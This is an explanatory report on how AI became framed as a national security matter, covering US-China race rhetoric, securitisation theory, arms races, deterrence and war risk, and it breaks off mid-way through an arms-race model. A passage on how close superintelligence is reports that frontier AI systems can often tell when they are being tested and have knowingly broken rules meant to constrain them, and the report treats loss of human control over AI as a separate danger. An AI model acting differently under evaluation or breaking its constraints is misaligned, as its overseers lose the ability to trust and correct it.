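# Securitisation, arms races and the risk of catastrophic war in AI competition

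## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Governments have long treated technologies such as nuclear weapons and code-breaking as matters of national security. Since about 2024, a growing number of American officials, company heads and writers have viewed artificial intelligence the same way and described its development as a race that the United States must win against China. Other writers argue that this view itself makes war between great powers more likely, both while countries compete to build AI far more capable than people and after such AI exists.

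In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump played the idea down a day after Amodei spoke. Trump expressed the reasoning behind the race when he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

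The argument against racing has five links:

1. Leaders present AI as a matter of national survival.
2. Rivals respond, and a race follows.
3. One side seeks a temporary lead, meaning a period in which it has more capable AI and its rivals have not yet caught up.
4. Fear of that lead, and the haste it causes, make war more likely before anyone has built superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks).
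5. The hostility and the weapons left over from the race make conflict more likely after superintelligence as well.

Each link can fail separately, and a true link does not prove the next. A president can call AI a matter of survival while the rival government has other priorities. A country can also win a lead without frightening anyone enough to fight over it. The combined probability therefore falls quickly. Someone who gives each of the first four links a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about 24% (0.7 to the fourth power). That figure would be the chance that racing raises the risk of war by this route, not the chance of war itself. It would still be serious, given the harm a nuclear war would do. Hostility can also outlast a race that ended peacefully, so later conflict does not depend on an earlier war.

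### Where the argument comes from

The argument took shape as a reply. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting superintelligence before the end of the decade. He had money riding on the forecast: an early sceptical review in Lawfare pointed out that he was raising an investment fund on the same thesis. In the closing essay, *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner named his position "AGI realism" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level) and gave it three tenets:

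- Superintelligence is a matter of national security, because it will be the most powerful weapon anyone has built.
- America must lead. Liberty would not survive China's getting there first, in his view, so the United States cannot simply pause. It has to build the necessary power supply and data centres at home and protect its laboratories from theft.
- "We need to not screw it up." Aschenbrenner has two failures in mind, mutual annihilation and AI that its makers cannot fully control. He considers both manageable, though not by improvisation.

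Aschenbrenner's plan depends mostly on the size of the American lead. He writes that a two-month lead would leave the United States no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would let it stop for six months at a critical point to check that its systems were under control. Once an American victory was clear, Washington would offer China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology.

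The name "realism" can mislead. In international relations, realism is the school that starts from the premise that there is no authority above states, and many realists expect states to band together against any state that grows too strong. Those realists would be wary of a plan that depends on China accepting American dominance.

Conrad Kunadu, whom the University of Oxford lists as a graduate student in international relations, answered Aschenbrenner in early February 2025 with the essay *National Security Is Not International Security*. It appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Kunadu objected that making one country safer can make the world more dangerous. He argued that American dominance would provoke resistance, that a lead might not last, and that military threats could become Washington's only reliable way to impose safety rules on others.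 He wrote the essay quickly and claimed only to show that AGI realism needs defending, not that all of it is wrong. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a separate critique on the same forum, draws on securitisation theory, the study of how leaders turn an issue into a security threat.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is the fullest scholarly restatement of the claim. It identifies three dangers for a country that races to develop AI: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI.

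Aschenbrenner accepts that there is a danger of war. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes when superintelligence arrives, and sees a real chance that the last stage of the race will take place during a world war. He disagrees with Kunadu about the remedy. Aschenbrenner thinks a comfortable lead is the safest way through the danger, while Kunadu thinks pursuing that lead creates much of the danger.

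In a comment under Kunadu's essay, a reader objected that if AI put one country centuries ahead in technology, that country could disable a rival's government and weapons at almost no cost, and the record of ordinary wars would be a poor guide. Kunadu agreed, provided that the step from AGI to superintelligence is very fast, armed forces absorb the new systems very quickly, and each additional unit of offensive power costs next to nothing. He doubted that the last condition would hold for at least the first couple of years, since someone would still have to build the drones and defend the data centres. He also said that he did not expect anyone in such a world to avoid war unless strong norms against attack already existed. His concession therefore strengthens the case for being first, but gives no reason to think the race is safer.

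China's response is among the links most open to doubt of the five. In the Chinese commentary *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* ("From 'artificial intelligence' to 'super intelligence'"), Mei Yang (2026) read Washington's latest measures as turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. A race would spread through readings like that. But ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed on 26 September to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with a session planned for November. Rendall and colleagues find that China, at least in public, neither talks nor behaves as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They doubt that Washington has raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. They worry that American talk of a race could bring one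 about.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though not everyone uses the term this way. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Jon Lindsay (2025) found definitions "all over the map", with some requiring only the kinds of thinking that matter to the economy and others requiring a new form of life. This vagueness matters for war and peace because a government watching for a rival's AGI has no agreed sign to look for.

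Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. In US federal documents, however, "Super Intelligence" can now mean any AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Ana-Maria Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Claire Carter, 2026) covers the force he announced within a week of the order, which Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will lead. This report uses "superintelligence" only in the older, narrower sense.

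An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress as AI systems improve AI. Better systems speed up the research that produces the next ones, and better chips and faster ways of making them can add to this feedback. Suppose one generation of AI takes twelve months to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The following three take six months, three months and six weeks, and the whole series, however long, takes less than two years. But if the growing difficulty of each improvement cancels the gain in speed, every generation takes twelve months and there is no explosion.

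The same example shows why a short lead might matter. A rival that starts six months late will have finished only one generation when the leader finishes its fourth. Real research is unlikely to follow such a regular pattern. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, who observe that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army.

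It is uncertain how near any of this is. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have shortened rapidly since then, and some researchers hold that AGI is already here. By late 2026, AI coding agents were playing a crucial role in engineering new AI, which Rendall and colleagues regard as arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. Frontier systems can often tell when their developers are testing them, and there is evidence that AI systems have knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them. Governments that take superintelligence seriously are therefore responding to existing developments as well as forecasts.

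### Decisive advantage and the nuclear deterrent

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough that its holder could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers. This is a very high bar, because a country can have better aircraft, better missiles and a larger economy than its enemy and still not dare to attack one that can destroy its cities in return.

That restraint is nuclear deterrence, in which one state refrains from attacking another because it expects retaliation it could not bear. The threat works only if the other state's nuclear weapons can survive a first attack and be used to retaliate, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Nuclear states protect this capability by putting some of their weapons where an attacker will struggle to find them, in submarines at sea or on mobile launchers on land.

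An attacker needs near-perfect success to overcome such a force. Suppose a country keeps ten missile submarines at sea, and an enemy has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one survives. A single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. When two rivals both have such forces, neither can gain by striking first, and neither has to hurry in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons.

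Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence would break nuclear deterrence. He imagines sensors that can locate the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and factories that make thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to get round them. If Fearon is right, a government that fears losing its deterrent may still be quick to fire in a crisis.

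Deterrence also explains why Aschenbrenner puts little faith in a treaty on superintelligence. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. If both had disarmed completely, a secret programme would have given one side an overwhelming advantage. He thinks a superintelligence treaty would create a similarly strong temptation to break out, because a lead of only months might be decisive. If such a lead would not be decisive, a treaty has a better chance of working and war over the gap is less likely.

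### Which conflicts count

Catastrophic conflict here means war between great powers, above all nuclear war. A conventional war between the United States and China over Taiwan would count, since both have nuclear weapons and either might use them to avoid defeat. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Aschenbrenner compares this to a Cold War in which most of the world's uranium lay under Berlin. Espionage, cyberattacks and wars between smaller states matter to the argument to the extent that they could draw the great powers in.

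Specialists disagree about when the danger would be greatest. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a debate over whether to worry more about the uncertain years before AGI or about what comes later. The argument therefore needs separate links for war before superintelligence and conflict after it.

War between states is also distinct from loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and people can no longer stop them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) treats the two as separate dangers of a race, alongside the concentration of power in a few hands. Either can happen without the other. Two governments with AI fully under their control could still fight a nuclear war, and a company could lose control of its systems in peacetime. Loss of control is relevant here when it changes the odds of war. A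 state that expects a rival to lose control of its AI has a reason to attack the project, even if it does not fear the rival itself.

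## Securitisation: how AI becomes a security matter

The argument against racing starts with leaders who present AI as a matter of national survival. Scholars of international relations call it securitisation when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their approach became known as the Copenhagen School, after the city where they worked at a peace research institute.

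### The five elements

The theory borrows an idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that some sentences change the world as well as describe it. A person who says "I do" at a wedding becomes married by saying it. Wæver argued in 1989 that talk of security works the same way, according to Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory*. A minister who calls migration a security threat seems to be reporting a fact, but is also claiming a right to deal with migration by unusual means.

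Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) takes the 1998 account apart into these elements:

- **A speaker**, usually someone with authority, such as a minister, a government or a military leader.
- **Something to protect**, which the theory calls the referent object. It is often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or the planet's climate.
- **An existential threat**, meaning a danger that the speaker says the protected thing may not survive.
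- **An audience** whose agreement the speaker needs. This may be the public, or a smaller group of politicians, officials or officers.
- **Extraordinary measures**, such as emergency powers, the suspension of civil rights or the use of force.

A speech that makes the claim is only a "securitising move". It succeeds when the audience accepts that the threat is real and that the measures are needed. Suppose a defence minister tells parliament that a foreign company could switch off the country's power grid, and asks for authority to seize its equipment without a court order. If parliament agrees, the issue has left normal politics. If it refuses, the move has failed. If it instead debates the matter for a year and then passes a purchasing rule, the issue has stayed within normal politics, however alarming the speech was.

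The audience is the weakest part of the theory because its founders never said exactly whose agreement counts. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* quotes other specialists' warning that, until this is settled, researchers will struggle to show that one explanation is better than another. Security claims about AI have several possible audiences, and they may disagree. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) gives the example of American officials telling Europeans that relying on Chinese AI hardware is a security threat. European firms that have used the hardware without trouble may not believe them, even if Congress does.

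Later scholars also objected to the emphasis on speeches. Baele and Thomson describe research on security practices, such as border fences, shared databases and new specialist agencies, which can turn an issue into a security matter without a dramatic announcement. A study of AI therefore has to examine government practices as well as speeches.

### Neighbouring ideas

Most political issues never become security issues. When a government debates a subject openly, spends money on it and weighs it against other goals, it has politicised the subject but not securitised it, as with a law on AI and copyright.

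Militarisation means bringing a technology into the armed forces or organising it around their needs. It often accompanies securitisation, but either can occur alone. An army can buy image-recognition software out of its normal budget without anyone claiming that the nation's survival depends on it. A government can declare an epidemic an existential threat and leave the army out of the response.

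Risk management is harder to separate from securitisation because it uses much of the same vocabulary. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) distinguish talk of threats from talk of risks. Talk of threats names an enemy or an immediate danger and justifies secrecy and exceptional action, whereas talk of risks describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions such as safety margins, testing and monitoring. They treat talk of risks as a milder kind of securitisation when it links AI to national security, though many of the resulting policies look like ordinary regulation. For example, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest AI models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that pharmaceutical and aviation companies already meet similar requirements.

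Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, uses a broader definition that is easier to apply to a technology. He considers AI more securitised whenever control over it moves from civilian and commercial actors to the national security establishment. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is at the most securitised end of his scale, energy production is somewhere in the middle, and the internet is near the other end. His definition includes quiet shifts that the Copenhagen test would miss, but it also includes changes that no audience had to approve.

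### If the threat is real

Securitisation theory is compatible with the common objection that some dangers do threaten survival, so calling AI a security matter may simply be accurate. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes the view that security is "a quality, not of threats but of their handling". Terrorism and traffic accidents are both real dangers, but many governments handle them differently. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year, yet since 2001 these governments have treated terrorism as a threat that justifies mass surveillance and war, while leaving road deaths to ordinary policy.

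Showing that American leaders are wrong about China or superintelligence would take separate evidence about the danger and the remedy, not just an account of how they securitise AI. Buzan and his colleagues generally wanted issues to return to normal bargaining, which they called desecuritisation, because emergency politics narrows debate and gives leaders more power. Critics answered that some problems, such as climate change, are grave enough to need emergency treatment. People disagree about AI in the same way, and the definition of securitisation cannot settle that disagreement.

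### Three American cases

The table applies the Copenhagen test to a 2024 proposal, Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", and his executive order renaming AI. In the proposal, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States start a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of AGI.

| | Commission's proposal, 2024 | Trump's remark, 13 September 2026 | Renaming order, 29 September 2026 |
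|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | An official advisory body | The president | The president |
| Thing to protect | American security | The American lead | The technology's public image |
| Claimed threat | A rival reaching AGI first | Losing to China, with no stated danger to survival | None |
| Audience | Congress | Reporters and voters | Federal agencies and the public |
| Measure sought | A huge state programme | No new measure | New wording in official documents |
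| Verdict | A full attempt, so far unsuccessful | A partial attempt | Not a securitising move |

Of the three, the commission's proposal fits the theory best. The original Manhattan Project was secret and under military control, so copying it would take AI development well outside normal politics. But private companies were still building the leading American models in late 2026, so Congress has not done what the commission asked.

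Trump's remark is harder to classify, because he used the rivalry with China as a reason not to act. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he accepted there could be guardrails, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that would not materialise. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, made the security claim explicit, saying that losing the American edge to China "would be a national security threat". Yet Johnson also wanted some safety measures, proposed one big meeting with industry leaders, and told people there was no need to panic, which a politician seeking emergency powers would be unlikely to say.

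*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the use of security language against regulation. It uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri finds this belief in the language of companies as well as politicians. OpenAI, for instance, warned the US government in March 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri argues that the belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that going faster improves security more than it harms it. He rejects all three. The third can fail even if the other two hold, because a country that builds systems faster may also give hackers and terrorists new tools.

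In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by individual states, a drastic measure that supporters justified by warning that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. Congress did not enact the ban. In the terms of the theory, the supporters made a securitising move and persuaded one chamber, but not the whole audience they needed.

The renaming order is a speech act in almost Austin's original sense, since Trump changed an official name by signing a document, but he declared no threat. Stanciuc reports that the order leaves the existing legal definition of AI in place, exempts old rules, contracts and grants, and applies only as far as the law allows. The only consultation it cites is a poll on Trump's social media account, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". Political Wire's *Trump Signs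 Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) notes that the accord company heads signed at the same time was voluntary. Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) adds that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The government was asking for less control over the industry, whereas emergency politics normally gives a government more.

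None of these three statements produced an extraordinary measure. Two policies come closer to being one. The first is the American controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which restrict trade for openly stated security reasons. But they began in 2022, before any of the three statements, and officials run them through standing regulations. Washington has also repeatedly loosened them, which looks more like bargaining than a response to a threat to survival.

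The other is the new Super Intelligence Force. It counts as a step towards securitisation on Leicht's definition because the director of national intelligence will lead it. Under the stricter Copenhagen definition, it would count as securitisation only if it took the issue out of normal politics, for example by secretly controlling what companies may build or publish. Coordinating agencies under existing law would not be enough.

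### What official documents contain

Single statements can mislead, so several researchers have counted words across many documents. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. They labelled passages with 30 themes, then recorded how often each theme appeared and which ones appeared together.

Their results differed sharply from one government body to another. Military themes made up 10.67% of the labels and regulation 3.34% in a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president. That report mentions China 696 times. In Biden's 2023 order, military themes made up 1.60% of the labels and regulation 20.32%. At the other extreme, a 2024 statement by the State Department names no enemy, threat or future risk, and the two researchers classed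 it as ordinary politics.

Part of this contrast is unsurprising, since a national security commission will write about armed forces. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also found that texts about threats came mostly from Trump's first term and texts about risks mostly from Biden's, but they had too few documents to separate the effect of the president from that of the institution. Word counts can reveal only attempts at securitisation. To show that an attempt succeeded, a researcher would need evidence that some audience accepted the claim and allowed an unusual measure because of it.

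Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025. They drew a network for each, linking terms that occur within 15 words of each other more often than they would by chance. They then asked which terms have the most links and which cluster around "safety".

Their measure of clustering corrects for how common each word is. If "safety" occurs in 10% of these short stretches of text and "robustness" in 2%, they would occur together in 0.2% by chance. If they actually occur together in 1%, that is five times as often as chance predicts. The measure divides the logarithm of that ratio by minus the logarithm of the proportion containing both words, which here gives about 0.35. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the two words always occur together.

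In the American texts, the terms closest to "safety" were "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34), qualities an engineer would test. In the European texts, the closest was "health" (0.52). The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and its closest neighbour was "stability" (0.24). "Risk" had the most links in the American network, connecting to about 39% of the other terms. None of the three jurisdictions' lists of leading terms includes a word for a foreign rival, an army or a war.

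Guo and Zhang start from the premise that all three governments have securitised AI, but their results fit risk management better, at least for the kind of document they studied. Their examples include the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order, and texts written to regulate products and services will contain the language of regulation. Defence strategies and campaign speeches might look very different. The study does give a reason for caution about agreements between governments, because when American and Chinese officials sign the same statement on AI safety, the Americans may be thinking of reliable software and the Chinese of social order.

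### What security policy did to science

Since about 2018 the United States and other countries have adopted research security rules, largely out of concern about China. These rules make scientists disclose foreign ties, attach conditions to funding and restrict visas. In *The Securitization of Science*, Wagner (2026) asked whether they had reduced joint research in the fields they were meant to protect. She used records of Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 and sorted fields by how easily their results could serve military purposes.

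The share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in every field. If security policy were the main cause, it should have fallen most in sensitive fields. It fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering, physics and similar subjects, but by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing, dentistry and other subjects with little military use. The overall share also fell partly because purely Chinese papers grew faster than papers with foreign co-authors. Wagner's totals imply that purely Chinese papers rose from about 464,000 in 2018 to 1.08 million in 2025, while papers with foreign co-authors rose from about 140,000 to about 230,000.

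Wagner also looked for changes in how computer scientists describe their work. She compared the titles and abstracts of about 4,000 papers with a Chinese affiliation from 2014 to 2017 with those of 5,000 from 2019 to 2023, and compared both sets with larger worldwide samples. The frequency of the word "jamming" fell by about 51% in the Chinese papers but rose by 382% worldwide. "Cryptography" fell by 63%, compared with 6% worldwide. "Agriculture" rose by 1,580% in the Chinese papers, more than five times the worldwide increase. Wagner's interpretation is that researchers have adapted by continuing their collaborations but describing them in less sensitive terms.

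The evidence for that reading is mixed. Use of "drone" rose by 629% in the Chinese papers, compared with 147% worldwide, even though a scientist who wanted to avoid attention would have good reason to leave the word out. A few extra papers can also produce a very large percentage change in the use of a rare word. Wagner says her data cannot show what caused any of the changes. The data also omit secret research and partnerships that never formed. Still, the pattern is evidence against the simple view that contact with a rival stops once a government declares a field a security matter.

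### The self-fulfilling prophecy

Some critics worry less about any one statement than about a general expectation that security agencies will take over AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Like Aschenbrenner's essays, it assumed that national security agencies would soon play a leading part in AI. In an essay written in the week after its publication, Leicht argued that such predictions could be self-fulfilling.

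**Governments could still choose not to treat AI as mainly a security matter.** Leicht found few signs in early 2025 that the Pentagon was taking over AI development. Its AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget, and he saw no mass recruitment of leading researchers and no large build-up of chips. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Leicht also saw incentives against a takeover. Investors were already paying for AI, competition among American companies was driving it forward, and much of Trump's coalition disliked government spending and interference in business. AI could follow the path of computers and the internet, which became essential to national power while remaining mostly in private hands.

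**Influential people nevertheless describe a security takeover as certain.** Leicht mentions essays on nationalisation and statements by the heads of AI companies. This is the easiest premise to accept, although people who predict a takeover may not want one.

**Many of those people would gain from securitisation.** Newcomers would struggle to displace an established AI company with close government ties and strong security. Defence contractors would gain long-lasting contracts. Safety advocates might win over Republicans who dislike regulating business but would accept controls on a strategic technology. These motives are plausible and are a reason to examine the predictions closely, but a contractor can profit from a real danger, so the motives do not show that the predictions are false.

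Researchers, campaigners and officials who expect AI to be securitised recast their proposals in security terms to stay relevant. More money and attention go to how to securitise AI, and fewer people ask whether to do it. Eventually governments adopt the policy because everyone has prepared for it.

The argument depends most on its last premise, which has the least evidence behind it. Rapid progress in AI could explain both the predictions and the government's growing interest, without the predictions causing that interest. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether new security powers tend to follow influential essays or new capabilities and dangerous incidents. Leicht offers no such test, and he concedes that an outside shock could overcome all the barriers he lists. The first premise has also weakened since he wrote, because an intelligence chief now leads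 a federal effort on AI. The voluntary accord suggests, however, that the White House still prefers to leave development to companies.

Leicht thinks a prophecy of this kind would be hard to reverse. Once information is secret and companies depend on defence contracts, many people have reasons to keep things as they are. He expects securitisation to weaken democratic oversight, because officials can dismiss outside experts for not having seen the secret evidence. It could also damage the competition that put American companies ahead. He worries that governments would restrict access to the best systems, and that states left behind might go to war before the leaders' advantage became decisive. He concedes that AI might be just as destabilising in civilian hands, in which case keeping it there would do little for peace.

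### Safeguards, secrecy and narrower targets

Saying that governments are over-securitising AI does not imply that they should ignore its dangers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe cases in which a government acting for national security also makes other countries safer. For example, a government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a biological weapon might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Preventing an attack would protect people far beyond that country's borders.

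The theft of model weights is another case. Weights are the numbers an AI model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The United States might order companies to guard their weights to keep them from China. The same protections would also keep the models from criminals and terrorists, and might slow an uncontrolled spread of dangerous capabilities. Describing AI as a security matter can also attract attention and money that ordinary regulation would not, and it has already drawn the US Department of Homeland Security into work on AI.

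States acting from self-interest can still reach an agreement that protects everyone, as they did with biological weapons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the United States ended its biological weapons programme to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons. Countries first gave up their programmes for reasons of national security and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. But biological weapons were hard to control and offered little that nuclear weapons did not. A government that expects AI to bring military supremacy and economic growth has far more to lose by holding back.

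The effect of securitisation depends largely on what a government names as the danger. If it names engineered disease or AI that escapes human control, a rival government has reason to fear the same thing, and both can act without threatening each other. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this a positive link between national and global security. But if a government names its rival's progress as the danger, it has to get ahead to protect itself, which gives the rival reason to feel less safe. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that in an extreme case a country might attack another's data centres to stop it from gaining an insurmountable lead.

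This suggests securitising particular capabilities and leaving AI progress in general to ordinary politics. Strict controls would apply to help with making pathogens or attacking power grids, but not to medical research, office software or most scientific uses. A rival would find it harder to read such controls as a bid for supremacy, and more of AI policy would stay open to debate.

The difficulty is that one general model can have both kinds of capability. Knowledge that helps a laboratory design a vaccine may help someone else design a virus, and a model trained to write software may also learn to break into it. Regulators would have to test for particular abilities and decide who may use them, often with incomplete evidence. There is also pressure to widen the list of dangerous capabilities. If officials add the ability to improve AI itself, the controls will cover most of what leading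 laboratories do. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that AI would probably have to be securitised before a government could register and monitor every model above a certain level of capability. They favour managing AI's risks through normal policy where possible. That works best for harms that tests can reveal in advance, and less well if a dangerous ability appears suddenly and leaves officials little time to respond.

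## Arms races and the security dilemma: does AI competition fit?

The second step in the argument against racing is that rivals respond to securitisation with efforts of their own, and a race follows. Writers usually call this an arms race, but the term's strict meaning is narrower than its everyday one, and much of the competition over AI falls outside it.

### What counts as an arms race

An arms race is a competitive military build-up in which each rival acts largely because of what the other does or what it expects the other to do. Two neighbours that expand their armies in the same decade are not in an arms race if one faces a rebellion and the other is fighting a third country, since neither would stop if the other did.

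Several other contests resemble arms races. In a commercial rivalry, companies compete for customers, and the loser forfeits money or goes out of business. In a technology race, states or companies compete to lead in a technology with many uses, such as semiconductors or spaceflight, and they may want wealth or prestige as much as military power. A race to a finish line, such as two laboratories seeking the same patent, ends once somebody wins the prize for arriving first. Arms races usually have no such end, because each new warship on one side makes the other side want more.

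AI competition has elements of all of these. American companies compete with one another for users, armed forces buy AI for their own purposes, and governments want their industries to lead. People who expect an intelligence explosion also see a finish line, which greatly changes the incentives. A country that falls behind in an open-ended contest can catch up later, but if there is a finish line, arriving a month late may be as bad as arriving ten years late. The temptation to cut corners is therefore greatest near the end.

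*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a type of weapon. Many instead describe a "technology race", which they accept could include an arms race in military uses of AI. One of the reviewed works, by Stafford and colleagues (2022), presents a model that combines features of nuclear arms races and patent races. In that model, competition is particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched, and spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

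The scholars' reason for rejecting the "arms race" label is strongest for AI that spreads gradually through an economy, as electricity did. It would be much weaker if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, because a civilian lead would then also be a military lead, and a rival would have to treat it as one.

### The security dilemma

Arms races can start between states that only want to be safe. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond, and the first state may end up no safer than before. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions.

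One is whether other states can tell offence from defence. A fortress cannot invade anybody, but a tank division can defend a border or cross it. The other is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to attack successfully or to hold out against an attack. Together they give four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
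| **Rivals cannot tell offence from defence** | Most dangerous: states seeking safety buy weapons that threaten others | A dilemma remains, but states can protect themselves without threatening others much |
| **Rivals can tell them apart** | Aggression may pay, but peaceful states can show their intentions and get some warning | Safest: states can choose purely defensive arms, and these work |

AI does badly on the first condition. The RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that states are especially likely to threaten one another by accident when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing tests of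 its capabilities are imprecise. Satellite photographs can show a row of bombers but not what the chips inside a data centre are doing.

Analysts disagree about the second condition. Some expect AI to favour attackers, for example by helping them invent new biological weapons. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence would break nuclear deterrence, offence would gain an enormous advantage, and AI competition would belong in the most dangerous cell of the table. It would belong in the cell beside that one if countermeasures would protect nuclear forces, as Fearon expects. States might then still misread each other's AI projects, but each could survive the mistake.

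In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about telling projects apart. They draw on research finding that arms control agreements work best when outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of society. AI in general meets neither condition. They think a project to build superintelligence would meet both, because it would look different from ordinary AI development and no economy would yet depend on its product. This assumes a visible gap between the two. If companies reach superintelligence through a series of useful products, each slightly better than the last, there may be no point at which an inspector could say that the dangerous project had begun.

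### Two theories with opposite advice

In a 1976 book, Jervis contrasted two accounts of how hostility between states grows. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want security, but each takes the other's precautions for aggression. Threats make matters worse, so a government should reassure its rival, show restraint and seek agreements. Historians who blame the First World War on mutual fear describe a spiral. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand and is watching for weakness. Concessions encourage it, so the other side should arm and show its resolve. The usual example is the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s.

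A government that applies the wrong model can do great harm. Firmness can turn a frightened rival into an enemy, while reassurance gives an expansionist rival time to prepare. The same evidence often fits both models. If China builds a large cluster of AI chips, an American who believes in the spiral model will see a response to American pressure, while one who believes in the deterrence model will see proof that the pressure was too weak.

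Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes AI competition as a spiral. The more American companies and officials present AI as a contest with one winner, the more reason China has to speed up, and Chinese progress then seems to justify the original alarm. Werner also believes that AI is too powerful to let a rival take the lead, but objects to announcing this in terms that a Chinese leader would hear as a threat of permanent subjugation.

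### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, expressed the spiral as a pair of equations. In each period, a side changes its level of arms by:

k × (rival's arms) − a × (own arms) + g

Here k measures how strongly the side reacts to its rival. The term with a represents the burden of its existing arms, which discourages it from adding more. Grievance, g, is hostility or ambition that would lead it to arm even against an unarmed rival.

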